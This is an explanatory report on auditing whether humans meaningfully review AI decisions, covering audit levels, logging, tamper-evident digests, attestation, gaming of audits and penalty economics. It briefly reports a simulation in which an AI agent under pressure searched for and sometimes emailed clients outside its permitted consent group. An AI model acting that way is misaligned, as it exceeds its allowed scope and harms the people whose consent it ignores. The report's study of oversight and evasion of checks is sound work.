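*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of companies that build the most capable AI. At higher levels, the auditor sees more, takes less on trust and can be more confident in the conclusion. The paper's cost figures are loose estimates, and its dates are forecasts from January 2026 that depended on investment.

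| Level | Time and access | What the audit can still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: limited** | Weeks to a few months; use of the model, some internal documents, a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| **2: moderate** | Months; samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
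| **3: high** | Years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception or collusion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| **4: very high** | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 1 looks too low for human oversight, because nominal review is a gap between documents and practice, and a level 1 auditor mostly accepts the company's account of its practice. A level 2 auditor reads records of actual decisions and asks staff how they make them, so they could find nominal review in the areas they sample. They would still have trouble finding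 it in a system that the company left off its list. Only a level 3 auditor has the authority to examine any system or process and look for what is missing.

A bank needs a less extensive audit than this. Outsiders have some evidence of its loan refusals, and an auditor checking only whether officers review them doesn't have to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. An audit with level 2 access to the lending department would probably be enough, and cost far less than $1 million.

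### Grading the audit itself

Two audits with the same access may not be equally trustworthy. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, what the auditor's AI shares with the AI under audit, and who could have altered the evidence.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the two AI systems share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | The people who run the system | Model, tools and hosting | The AI's own account |
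| **1** | Another team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | Logs that the provider controls |
| **2** | An outside firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud provider | Records that reveal later changes |
| **3** | A third party, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays the auditor | No AI component, and the auditor has a separate route to the data | Records that also reveal fabrication at the start |

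The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. If a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor runs the bank's own model on that model's account of itself, the audit gets 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that a firm seeking a good opinion it doesn't deserve has to defeat only the weakest of the three protections.

The middle column matters when the auditor uses AI to read files, as one with 12,000 of them might. An AI from the same family as the bank's may share its blind spots, and adding more copies hardly helps. If n auditors' misses have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth only

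n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent auditors. With a correlation of 0.5, nine are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how a weak audit might perform. In their example, an internal team uses an AI from the same family as the one it audits, and 90% of the auditing AI's misses come from weaknesses the two share. The auditing AI catches about 10% of the errors that the first AI missed. If the team reports 60% of what it finds, 5.9% of those errors come to light. An audit by an outside firm with different technology and the strongest evidence would reveal between 77% and 90% of them, depending on the type of fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the 90% share of misses and the 60% reporting rate, so the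 results illustrate the argument and don't measure any real audit.

A single grade can hide useful differences. In the same model, an outside firm that checks tamper-evident records with AI from the same family as the bank's gets 0. A bank that audits itself also gets 0, but the outside firm would catch 90% of cases in which somebody altered the log afterwards. Ghanem and Al-Bander require auditors to publish all three grades, and readers should look at those first. An auditor who reads the 150 files personally avoids most of the shared-model problem, though the same cases may be hard for both people and software.

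Genuine evidence may cover only part of what happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded the contents of thousands of public web addresses. For 74 of them, it recorded exactly 8,388,608 bytes because its tool stopped reading there. Such a record could carry a genuine signature and still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to show whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it left out and why. The bank's signed list of refusals would need a note that it excludes the phone app, or the auditor could draw no conclusions about app users.

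### What happened in New York

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different races and sexes. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. The law doesn't require anyone to check whether a recruiter read the applications, so it offers no direct evidence about audits of human oversight. But its auditors and regulators faced the same problems with definitions, lists and careless reading.

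For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers may still have complied, because each employer decides whether the law covers its tool. The law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override a human conclusion. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

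Under this definition, an employer can avoid the audit by claiming that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among many, and nobody checks the recruiters either. If a firm relies on its reviewers to escape a duty, a rule on human oversight would need to make the firm prove that they really review.

The audits that employers did publish were hard to use. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 116 of them, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. There was no central public register, and some employers replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Many applicants hadn't given their race or sex, which could change the result. In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their sex and the tool rejected them all. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be 0.53 instead of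 0.8. Missing cases can distort an audit of oversight in the same way if they are the ones nobody reviewed.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of its enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible breaches, though one company may account for several. These concerned the quality of the companies' audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

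The department and the Comptroller had the same documents, so the difference came from how they read them. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and access to the city's technology office, but used neither. If all 17 problems were real, the department recognised about one in 17. An auditor at the bank who recognised lapses at the same rate would have an 84% chance of finding none in 150 files with a 2% lapse rate.

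Compliance may have been worse overall than among these 32 companies. They came from lists of employers that had already published audits, as Timko and Schmidt note, so the comparison left out every employer that had not. The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

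The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of 13 recommendations, including better complaint handling and demonstrations of the tools. But Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding breaches without them. Those would have been the most useful changes, since structured reviews often catch breaches that individual complaints can't, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The department may still change course, as it has a new commissioner, more staff and a new analytics division. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement, including of algorithmic decision-making.

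### How firms adapt to an audit

A firm that knows what an auditor will check, and when, can prepare for it. If the bank expects a visit in March, it can borrow officers from other departments that month and send them back in April. The auditor can respond by sampling files from the whole year, but then the bank may fill in missing reasons for old refusals before the auditor arrives. The auditor could make this harder by collecting copies of the records at unpredictable times during the year.

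A firm can also satisfy the measure but defeat its purpose, as when officers leave files open without reading them. Similarly, a Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role (reported in Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). For example, a tool could favour one group for management jobs and another for warehouse jobs, so that the overall rates balance.

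*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports a figure to a regulator in each of 12 rounds. In most of its audit schedules, the auditor checks about four rounds and learns the true figure for each. The auditor flags a report if it differs from the true figure by more than chance would explain. The threshold is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the reported share and n is the number of cases behind it. The simulation tests five ways the firm could cheat.

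| What the firm does | How it fares |
|---|---|
| Reports the figure from two rounds earlier | Regular audits catch it slowly |
| Always adds five percentage points | The first audit catches it |
| Makes five estimates and reports the best | Regular audits catch it after about three rounds |
| Adds five points and bases the report on fewer cases | Audits on a fixed schedule never catch it |
| Adds five points only in rounds without an audit | No audit catches it if the firm knows the dates |

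The fourth method, cutting the number of cases, works because the auditor's formula tolerates a larger gap when there are fewer cases. For a share near 50%, the tolerated gap is 3.1 points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100, which is enough to hide the firm's five-point lie. Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to flag any report with fewer than 500 cases, which catches the firm at the first audit. It would also flag an honest firm that had few cases, so a small bank with 300 refusals a year would need a different minimum.

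An auditor can defeat the fifth method by keeping the audit dates secret. When the auditor picked four rounds at random and didn't reveal them, it caught the firm in all 30 runs, whether the firm cheated throughout or tried to guess the dates. This isn't surprising, because a firm that guesses the dates escapes only if it gets all four right, and there are 495 ways to choose four rounds from 12. Choosing the dates at random but announcing them didn't help.

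Burnat and Davidson also tried an auditor who checks every later round after seeing a suspicious gap. This halved the unchecked misreporting by a firm that always adds five points, compared with regular audits. It made no difference with a firm that knew the original audit dates, since that firm was honest on those dates and never aroused suspicion. More audits also produce more false findings. A stricter standard of proof limits them, but in the simulation it delayed catching the firm that picked its best estimate.

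A bank that keeps to the letter of the rule is harder to catch by surprise. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates 80 competing firms that learn by trial and error how closely to approach a legal limit, and copy profitable rivals. Replacing a vague rule with a precise, machine-readable one raised the share of firms that ended up just inside the limit from 37% to 41%, and the simulation's index of consumer harm from 0.175 to 0.202. The clearer rule helped firms find the cheapest conduct that still complied.

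He then had the regulator vary its audits at random and add an outcome check, which could trigger action on signs of harm even if the firm was within the limit. The expected number of audits stayed the same, and harm fell to 0.177. Further runs, which removed one part at a time, showed that the outcome check accounted for most of the reduction. Harm was 0.197 without the outcome check and 0.179 without the randomness. Raising the number of audits by a third, with neither addition, left harm at 0.196. Even with both, four firms in five used strategies close to the limit or beyond it.

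Neither simulation uses data on real firms, and the results depend on numbers their designers chose. Randomness was decisive for Burnat and Davidson but made almost no difference for He, because they model different kinds of cheating. An unexpected audit exposes a firm that breaks the rule by misreporting only between audits, but an auditor who checks only the rule will find nothing wrong at a firm that stays just inside the limit. Similarly, if the bank's officers keep every file open for the required ten minutes without reading it, a surprise visit will show only that they met the requirement. To detect the problem, the auditor would have to measure how many wrong refusals get past the officers.

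## What logs and attestation can prove

The auditor at the bank relied mostly on logs, which are records, made as events happen, of what an AI system did and how a person responded. A log is good evidence only if it contains the right facts and the bank couldn't have rewritten it before the auditor arrived. Cryptography can do a lot to prevent rewriting, but it can't supply facts that nobody recorded.

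### One application, from recommendation to letter

At 9:02 one morning, the bank's AI system recommends refusing application 4471 because the applicant's income looks too low. A loan officer opens the file at 10:14 and notices that the system has read a fortnightly payslip as a monthly one. The officer reverses the refusal at 10:25, and the bank sends a loan offer that afternoon.

Most logging systems would record the input, the output, the times and the model version. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that this isn't enough, because many serious failures come from how people and software divide the work. It proposes that logs also record when authority passes between them, where a person checked the work, and who made the final decision. A useful log for application 4471 might contain these entries.

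| Question | Entry | What could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| **What did the system recommend?** | Refuse, income too low; model version 3.2; 9:02 | The officer reviewed an outdated recommendation |
| **What did the officer see?** | AI summary, three payslips, credit record | The officer saw only the summary |
| **Who reviewed it?** | Officer 17, who may reverse refusals up to $50,000 | The reviewer had no power to reverse it |
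| **For how long?** | 10:14 to 10:25, no other file open | The officer approved a batch at once |
| **What did they do, and why?** | Reversed; "payslip is fortnightly" | The officer copied the AI's reasoning |
| **What took effect?** | Loan offer based on the reversal, sent 15:40 | The software refused the loan again later |

The last entry is easy to forget. If the software rescores the application at noon and sends a refusal, a log that ends with the officer's click will show a successful reversal even though the applicant never got the loan.

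Logs also often omit the officer's authority. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that an ordinary log of actions can't establish whether a human was able to intervene, because that depends on whether the person had the authority to do so and enough time before the decision took effect. Janssen plans to test this by giving panels of experts different kinds of records but has not reported results, so for now the claim rests on reasoning alone.

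Logs should also include steps that an agent started but did not follow through on. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a small Hong Kong asset manager whose AI agent had to email updates to clients who met certain criteria, including consent to marketing. A manager kept complaining that the emails reached too few people. The agent searched for people outside the permitted group in all 15 runs, but emailed someone outside it in only two. The record of sent emails alone would give a failure rate of 13%, while the search history would give 100%.

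Recording what the software does takes fairly little work. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up a logging system in about 32 person-hours. But the system recorded which customer organisation used the AI, not which person oversaw it. To fix this, the company would have to change how users log in and how the system stores records, which might conflict with data privacy.

### When several agents share a decision

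The record is harder to assemble if one agent fetches the applicant's credit history, another drafts the recommendation and a third sends it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that no single log then captures the whole decision. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a format that ties the logs of all the agents involved to the result they produced. Each log has an optional field for the agent run that started it. If a firm leaves this field blank, an investigator may not be able to tell who delegated what to whom.

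Even a complete list of steps may not show which one mattered. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) demonstrates this with an invented chain of four steps. One step retrieves information, another acts on it, and the other two have no effect on the outcome. An investigator can test a step by changing it and replaying the run. But if the later steps make fresh random choices during the replay, changing an irrelevant step at the start appears to matter exactly as much as changing the retrieval, because the retrieval also runs again and may return something different.

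If the replay reuses the original random choices, the useless steps correctly show zero effect, so the log must record those choices. Even then, the retrieval shows zero effect in about one run in ten, because its direct influence on the outcome cancels its influence through the later step. A zero therefore doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant. Mahale has tested the method only on this small invented chain, not on a working system. But his results suggest that an investigator should be cautious about claiming that an officer's approval early in a long chain made no difference.

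### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act will require logs but barely mentions the reviewer. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as legislators amended it in July 2026.

| Article | Duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| **12** | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The events must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. |
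| **19** | The developer must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. |
| **26** | The organisation using the system has the same duty for the logs it controls. Banks that financial services law already regulates keep them with the records that law requires. |

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must identify the people who verified the result. The bank's log could arguably satisfy the article without naming the loan officer or recording how long they spent on a file.

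A six-month retention period is also short for an annual audit. An auditor who arrives in December may find that a firm has already deleted its logs from before June. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) classifies keeping logs for less than six months as a compliance gap. It also counts logs that omit the operator's identity, are filled in by hand, or cover only a sample of cases. Requiring the operator's identity is stricter than the wording of Article 12, but anyone monitoring human review would need that information.

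None of these duties applies yet. The July amendment moved them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Article 14, on human oversight, moved to the same dates. Legislators said they delayed the rules because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

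Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain AI-assisted decisions, has applied since 2 August 2026. Mahale notes the odd result that, for sixteen months, a refused applicant may be able to ask what part the AI played, though the Act does not require the bank to keep the log that would support its answer.

The delay leaves time to improve the standards. The contents page of a draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists "natural persons involved in review" only under remote biometric identification. A companion draft on human oversight was open for comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Extending the logging draft's entry on reviewers to other high-risk decisions would be a small change to the text and would give auditors much more evidence.

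### A chain of three records

A firm that keeps its own log could rewrite it after a complaint. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable by using digests. A digest is a short code that software calculates from a record, and even a tiny change to the record normally produces a different code. The software calculates each new digest (D) from the new record and the digest before it:

Dₙ = H(recordₙ, Dₙ₋₁)

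H is the rule for calculating digests. Real systems use rules such as SHA-256, which produces a 64-character code, but simple arithmetic is enough to show the principle. In this example, H multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the number of seconds the officer had the file open, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The digest before the first record is 0.

Suppose an officer opens three files, for 640, 8 and 585 seconds. The first digest is the remainder when 640 is divided by 97, which is 58. Each later digest is the remainder when 7 times the previous digest, plus the new time, is divided by 97. The second is therefore 26 (from 58 × 7 + 8 = 414), and the third is 88 (from 26 × 7 + 585 = 767). The bank sends 88 to an outside auditor. Later, somebody at the bank wants to hide the eight-second review.

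| Version of the log | Digest after file 1 | Digest after file 2 | Digest after file 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 58 | 26 | 88 |
| **File 2 changed to 608 seconds** | 58 | 44 | 20 |
| **File 2 deleted** | 58 | none | 21 |

If the bank changes or deletes the middle record, the chain no longer ends in 88, so the auditor can see that someone has tampered with it.

The toy rule would be useless in practice because it has only 97 possible digests. Changing 8 seconds to 105 would leave the final digest at 88, so the auditor would not notice the change. SHA-256 has so many possible digests that finding such a match is meant to be impractical.

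Without the auditor's copy of the last digest, the bank could change a record, recalculate every later digest and present a chain that looks intact. It could also cut records off the end. If the bank sends a digest only once a day, it can still rewrite that day's records before sending it. The auditor also needs copies of the records, because a digest can show that a record is missing but can't restore it.

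Suppose the software sent a fourth refusal without any officer opening the file. Nobody logged a review, so the chain still ends in 88 and passes every check. It would also pass if a script had held the first file open for 640 seconds while the officer was at lunch. Kainan and Hershman likewise warn that a validly signed record may be incomplete or false.

### Finding the reviews that nobody logged

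Reconciliation means comparing two sets of records that should match. Suppose the bank's letters and payments show that it issued 10,000 loan decisions in a quarter, but the log contains only 9,400 reviews. The bank would then need to explain why the other 600 decisions have no logged review.

Some may have innocent explanations. Perhaps 220 were second copies of letters the bank had already sent, and officers reviewed another 130 on paper while the system was down. If the bank can produce the earlier letters and the dated paper notes, 250 decisions remain. These are lapses unless the bank finds other evidence that somebody reviewed them.

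The auditor should match log entries to individual applications, not just compare the totals. A log with 10,000 entries could contain 600 duplicates, which would hide 600 missing reviews. The auditor should also check that each review came before the letter went out, because a review at four o'clock can't have affected a letter sent at noon.

As with the list of refusals, the count of decisions should come from outside the bank, such as from the company that posts its letters or the system that pays out its loans. The bank could still invent the missing 600 reviews, but each would have to name an officer and a time, so the auditor could look for officers who seem to have had two files open at once.

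For an AI company's internal agents, an auditor could match every change to the software in use against a record of its review. Kainan and Hershman propose an automated gate that checks the signed record for each change before it takes effect and blocks any change without one. The bank could similarly stop its mailing system from printing a refusal until it received a signed review. This would prevent lapses instead of finding them three months later.

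However, the gate can enforce only what the record format requires. Kainan and Hershman's format requires a firm to name an accountable owner, but naming a reviewer is optional. In their worked example, the owner and the reviewer are the same person. A firm that wanted real review would have to require every record to name a reviewer other than the owner. Kainan and Hershman describe the components of the system but don't report results from using it.

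### How attestation works

A log may be intact even if the software that produced it wasn't the software the bank described. An attestation can help an outsider check which software ran or which record it made. It is a digitally signed statement, often produced by secure hardware. Only the holder of a secret key can sign it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a working prototype for testing AI models. The prototype uses an enclave, a sealed part of a computer designed so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what happens inside.

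1. When the enclave starts, a secure chip calculates digests of the basic system software and the program it has loaded. These digests are called measurements.
2. The chip signs the measurements with a secret key that nobody can extract. The program can add something for the chip to sign, such as the digest of a result.
3. An outsider compares the measurements with those of a program they already know and trust.
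4. The outsider checks the signature with the hardware vendor's public key, which confirms that a genuine chip produced it.

The bank's trusted program might release a refusal letter only after an officer has opened the file and signed a decision. Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show whether it is any good, so the measurements would still match if it included a button that approves fifty files at once. An auditor would therefore have to read the code before relying on attestation.

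Schnabl and colleagues use enclaves for audits in which the auditor and the AI company don't trust each other. The company encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts the test questions, so that only the enclave can open them. The enclave runs the test and produces a signed statement that goes into a public log and ties the score to that model and that test. The company never sees the questions, so it can't train its model to pass them, and the auditor never sees the model. A user can later get a signed statement that an answer came from the audited model. In principle, a loan applicant could check that the bank had scored them with that model.

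### What attestation costs

The prototype ran a small version of the AI model Llama 3.1. The table compares the prototype's cost and speed with those of other hardware. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Hardware | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| **Enclave on ordinary processors** | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| **Ordinary processors with the same number of cores** | $2.61 | 2.04 |
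| **Graphics processor (GPU), common for AI** | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and was about 110 times slower. The paper's lower multiple, 21.7, compares the GPU with ordinary processors outside an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

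They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model answered 51% of the questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 59% for the uncompressed model. The enclave can certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike.

A bank could probably afford this. If each refusal took 2,000 tokens, 12,000 refusals a year would cost about $1,400 in the enclave and $29 on the GPU. An AI company whose agents used a billion tokens a day would pay $58,000 a day instead of $1,200, and the largest models wouldn't fit in the enclave. For human oversight, however, attestation matters most for the program that shows files to officers and records their decisions. That program doesn't need a GPU, so even an AI company could run it in an enclave fairly cheaply.

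Everyone involved has to trust the hardware vendor, which in the prototype was Amazon's cloud business. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware, so that each party can choose which result to trust. But a flaw in any one vendor's hardware could then leak the company's model.

### Checking AI rules between rival states

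Governments that agree to limit AI would face a harder problem than a bank's auditor, because another state may try much harder than a bank to hide what it does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could verify rules about projects that use thousands of advanced AI chips for months. Inspectors would have to check that a state's declared uses follow the rules and that it has no undeclared ones. The paper identifies six largely independent ways to do this.

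| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| **Network taps** | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| **Sensors** | Power meters and other sensors help check that declared uses add up to the total | Inspectors probably need their own trusted computers |
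| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff report violations confidentially | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie convincingly |
| **Intelligence agencies** | Agencies gather their own evidence | Other countries can't easily check it |

Sensors make it possible to compare a data centre's power use with the computing its operators declare. If the power use suggests 10,000 hours of heavy computing and the operators declare 9,400, they have to explain the 600-hour difference.

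Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power, and recommend safeguards such as requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

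The technical methods would establish which models, data and code a state used. But if a treaty required people to approve certain AI decisions, chips and power meters would reveal very little about whether those people had read what they approved. Inspectors would need to ask the approvers and their colleagues. Interviews are therefore the most useful method for checking human oversight, and they are also among the closest to ready.

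### Reading, thinking and the other server

The bank could give each officer a small device with a signing key, so that every review carries a digital signature. Together with the other tools, this would give the auditor several kinds of evidence.

| Tool | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Chained log with an outside copy of the digest** | Nobody has changed or removed a record since the bank sent the digest | Whether the record was true, and whether others are missing |
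| **Reconciliation** | Every decision on the outside list has a review record | Decisions missing from that list, and the quality of the reviews |
| **Officer's signing key** | This key approved this version of the decision | Who used the key, and whether they read the file |
| **Attestation** | This program ran on genuine hardware | What ran on other machines |

None of these tools can prove that a person read a file and thought about it. A nominal review can produce the same kind of log entry as a meaningful one, so *Traccia* (2026), which describes a logging platform, goes too far when it claims that storing the reviewer's identity, decision and comments puts the AI Act's human oversight requirement into practice. Planted test cases come closer to proving that a review was meaningful.

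The tools also can't prove by themselves that every decision went through the approved software. The bank could run that software on one server while an old program sent refusals from another. The first server's attestation would be genuine and its log complete, so better cryptography there wouldn't reveal the second server. An auditor would find it only by comparing the log with refusal letters from both servers, following a tip, or searching the bank's systems.

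### Watching the reviewers

Managers could use the log's timings to rank officers by speed, which would push officers towards the nominal review that the log was meant to detect. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but doesn't require their consent.

The bank could reduce the intrusion by logging officers under numbers instead of names. Someone outside management, such as a works council, would hold the list of names, and managers would see only team averages. The auditor would still need access to the names, because otherwise the bank could invent officers to account for missing reviews. The bank could also keep a basic record of every review but detailed timings for only a random tenth. For 12,000 refusals, the auditor would have about 1,200 detailed records, enough to reveal widespread rushing.

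Logs can also expose trade secrets, especially if they include each agent's instructions, reasoning and tool use, as Kainan and Hershman want. The AI Act protects trade secrets and requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential.

*Traccia*'s platform calculates digests of the original input and output, and removes sensitive details before a record leaves the system. An auditor who doubted a deletion could ask to see the original on the firm's premises and check it against the digest. Alternatively, the auditor's program could read the full logs inside an enclave and release only the results, such as the number of decisions without a review. This would protect the secrets well, but the auditor might miss anything the program wasn't written to detect, such as an odd comment from an officer.

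### What happened when trucks got electronic logs

The United States has already imposed hard-to-fake logs on a large industry. Federal rules limit most truck drivers who carry freight to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour period, after which they must take ten hours off. Many drivers used to record their hours on paper and could easily under-report them. From December 2017, most had to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving. Inspectors began ordering trucks without the required device off the road in April 2018.

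*Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*, by Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller (2021), compares small trucking firms that had to adopt the devices with large firms, many of which already had them. Violations of the hours rules fell, particularly at small firms. But the researchers found no evidence that accidents fell, and drivers at small firms committed more speeding and other unsafe driving violations, probably because drivers who could no longer drive past the hours limits tried to cover the same distance in less time.

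The devices made drivers at small trucking firms keep to the hours rules more often, even though these firms are numerous and hard to supervise. That is encouraging evidence about compliance, but less encouraging about safety, which is the purpose of the rules. The comparison isn't perfect, because large and small firms differ in other ways, and a truck's movement is much easier to measure than a loan officer's attention. But the drivers were still under the same pressure to deliver on time, and loan officers with daily targets are in a similar position.

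Suppose the bank's log enforces ten minutes per file, but the daily target stays at 210 files. The officers would need 35 hours a day, so they would have to miss the target or find a way around the log, perhaps by keeping several files open at once. To get meaningful reviews, the bank would also have to lower the target or hire more officers.

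## When a penalty deters a firm that will probably not be caught

Lower targets and extra officers cost money, and a bank may prefer not to pay for them if it expects nobody to notice. Suppose a large bank would need 100 more loan officers, at $100,000 a year each, to review its refusals properly. It saves $10 million a year by continuing with nominal review. A penalty can cancel that saving, but the bank will also consider how likely it is to have to pay.

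### Penalty times probability

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders make this kind of calculation, an idea that Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply to AI systems. If q is the detection probability, F the penalty and g the gain from the lapse, a firm that cares only about money complies when

q × F ≥ g

The smallest penalty that deters is therefore the gain divided by the probability of detection, or g ÷ q. For a gain of $10 million, a detection probability of 0.32 requires a penalty of $31.25 million, and a probability of 0.05 requires $200 million. These figures include any gains the firm has to hand back.

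The 0.32 comes from an example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026). A company has 20 controls, which are safeguards such as a rule that an officer must open the file before a refusal letter goes out. An auditor inspects 8 of the 20. If an inspected control is faulty, the auditor has a 0.8 chance of finding the fault. The chance of finding a particular fault is therefore 8/20 × 0.8 = 0.32.

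Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that regulators should find faults more reliably, or choose better which controls to inspect, rather than hire more auditors. Their numbers only partly support this. An auditor who never missed a fault in the 8 inspected controls would raise the detection probability to 0.40, while one who inspected 16 controls with the original miss rate would raise it to 0.64. The assumed 0.8 chance of recognising a fault in an inspected control is also probably too optimistic for human review, because a nominal review can leave the same records as a real one. If the auditor recognises only one faulty review process in five, the detection probability drops to 0.08 and the penalty must be $125 million to deter the firm. In that case, planted test cases would help more than extra visits.

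### Three audits and three years of savings

An auditor who misses a fault in one audit may find it in the next. The chance of finding it at least once in three yearly audits is 1 − 0.68³, or 0.686. This seems to allow a much smaller penalty of about $14.6 million.

Repeated audits justify a smaller penalty if the lapse brings in $10 million only once, for example because the bank never bought a reviewing system. But nominal review saves $10 million every year. A bank that continues until an auditor catches it expects to gain $10 million in the first year, $6.8 million in the second (because there is a 68% chance that it is still undetected) and $4.6 million in the third, or about $21.4 million in total. Dividing that by 0.686, the chance of being caught within three years, gives a required penalty of $31.25 million, the same as for a single year. Each extra year increases the bank's expected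 gain as well as its chance of being caught, so repeated audits don't justify a smaller penalty unless the penalty also grows with the length of the lapse.

The 0.686 also depends on the auditor choosing eight controls afresh each year. If the auditor always inspects the same eight and the bank knows which, the bank can cut corners on the other twelve indefinitely. Also, an auditor who missed a nominal review last year because the paperwork looked good will probably miss it again this year.

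### The inspector has a choice too

So far the detection probability has been fixed, but inspectors decide how often to inspect based on what they expect to find. Game theorists study this with the inspection game. In the version below, an inspection costs the inspector $0.4 million and always reveals any lapse. Finding a lapse is worth $2 million to the inspector, in money or in credit with the government. The penalty is $40 million. The table shows the payoffs in millions of dollars, with the bank's first.

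| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank cuts review** | −30, 1.6 | 10, 0 |
| **Bank keeps review** | 0, −0.4 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices by the inspector and the bank is stable. Once visits deter lapses, they are no longer worthwhile for the inspector, as with monitors paid for what they find. The inspector then stays away, the bank cuts review, and visits become worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by switching.

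Let x be the chance that the bank cuts review and y the chance that the inspector visits. A visit earns the inspector 2x − 0.4 on average, which is zero when x is 0.2. Cutting review earns the bank 10 − 40y on average, which is zero when y is 0.25. So the bank cuts review 20% of the time and the inspector visits 25% of the time. In general, the rate of lapses is the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a finding, and the rate of inspection is the gain from a lapse divided by the penalty.

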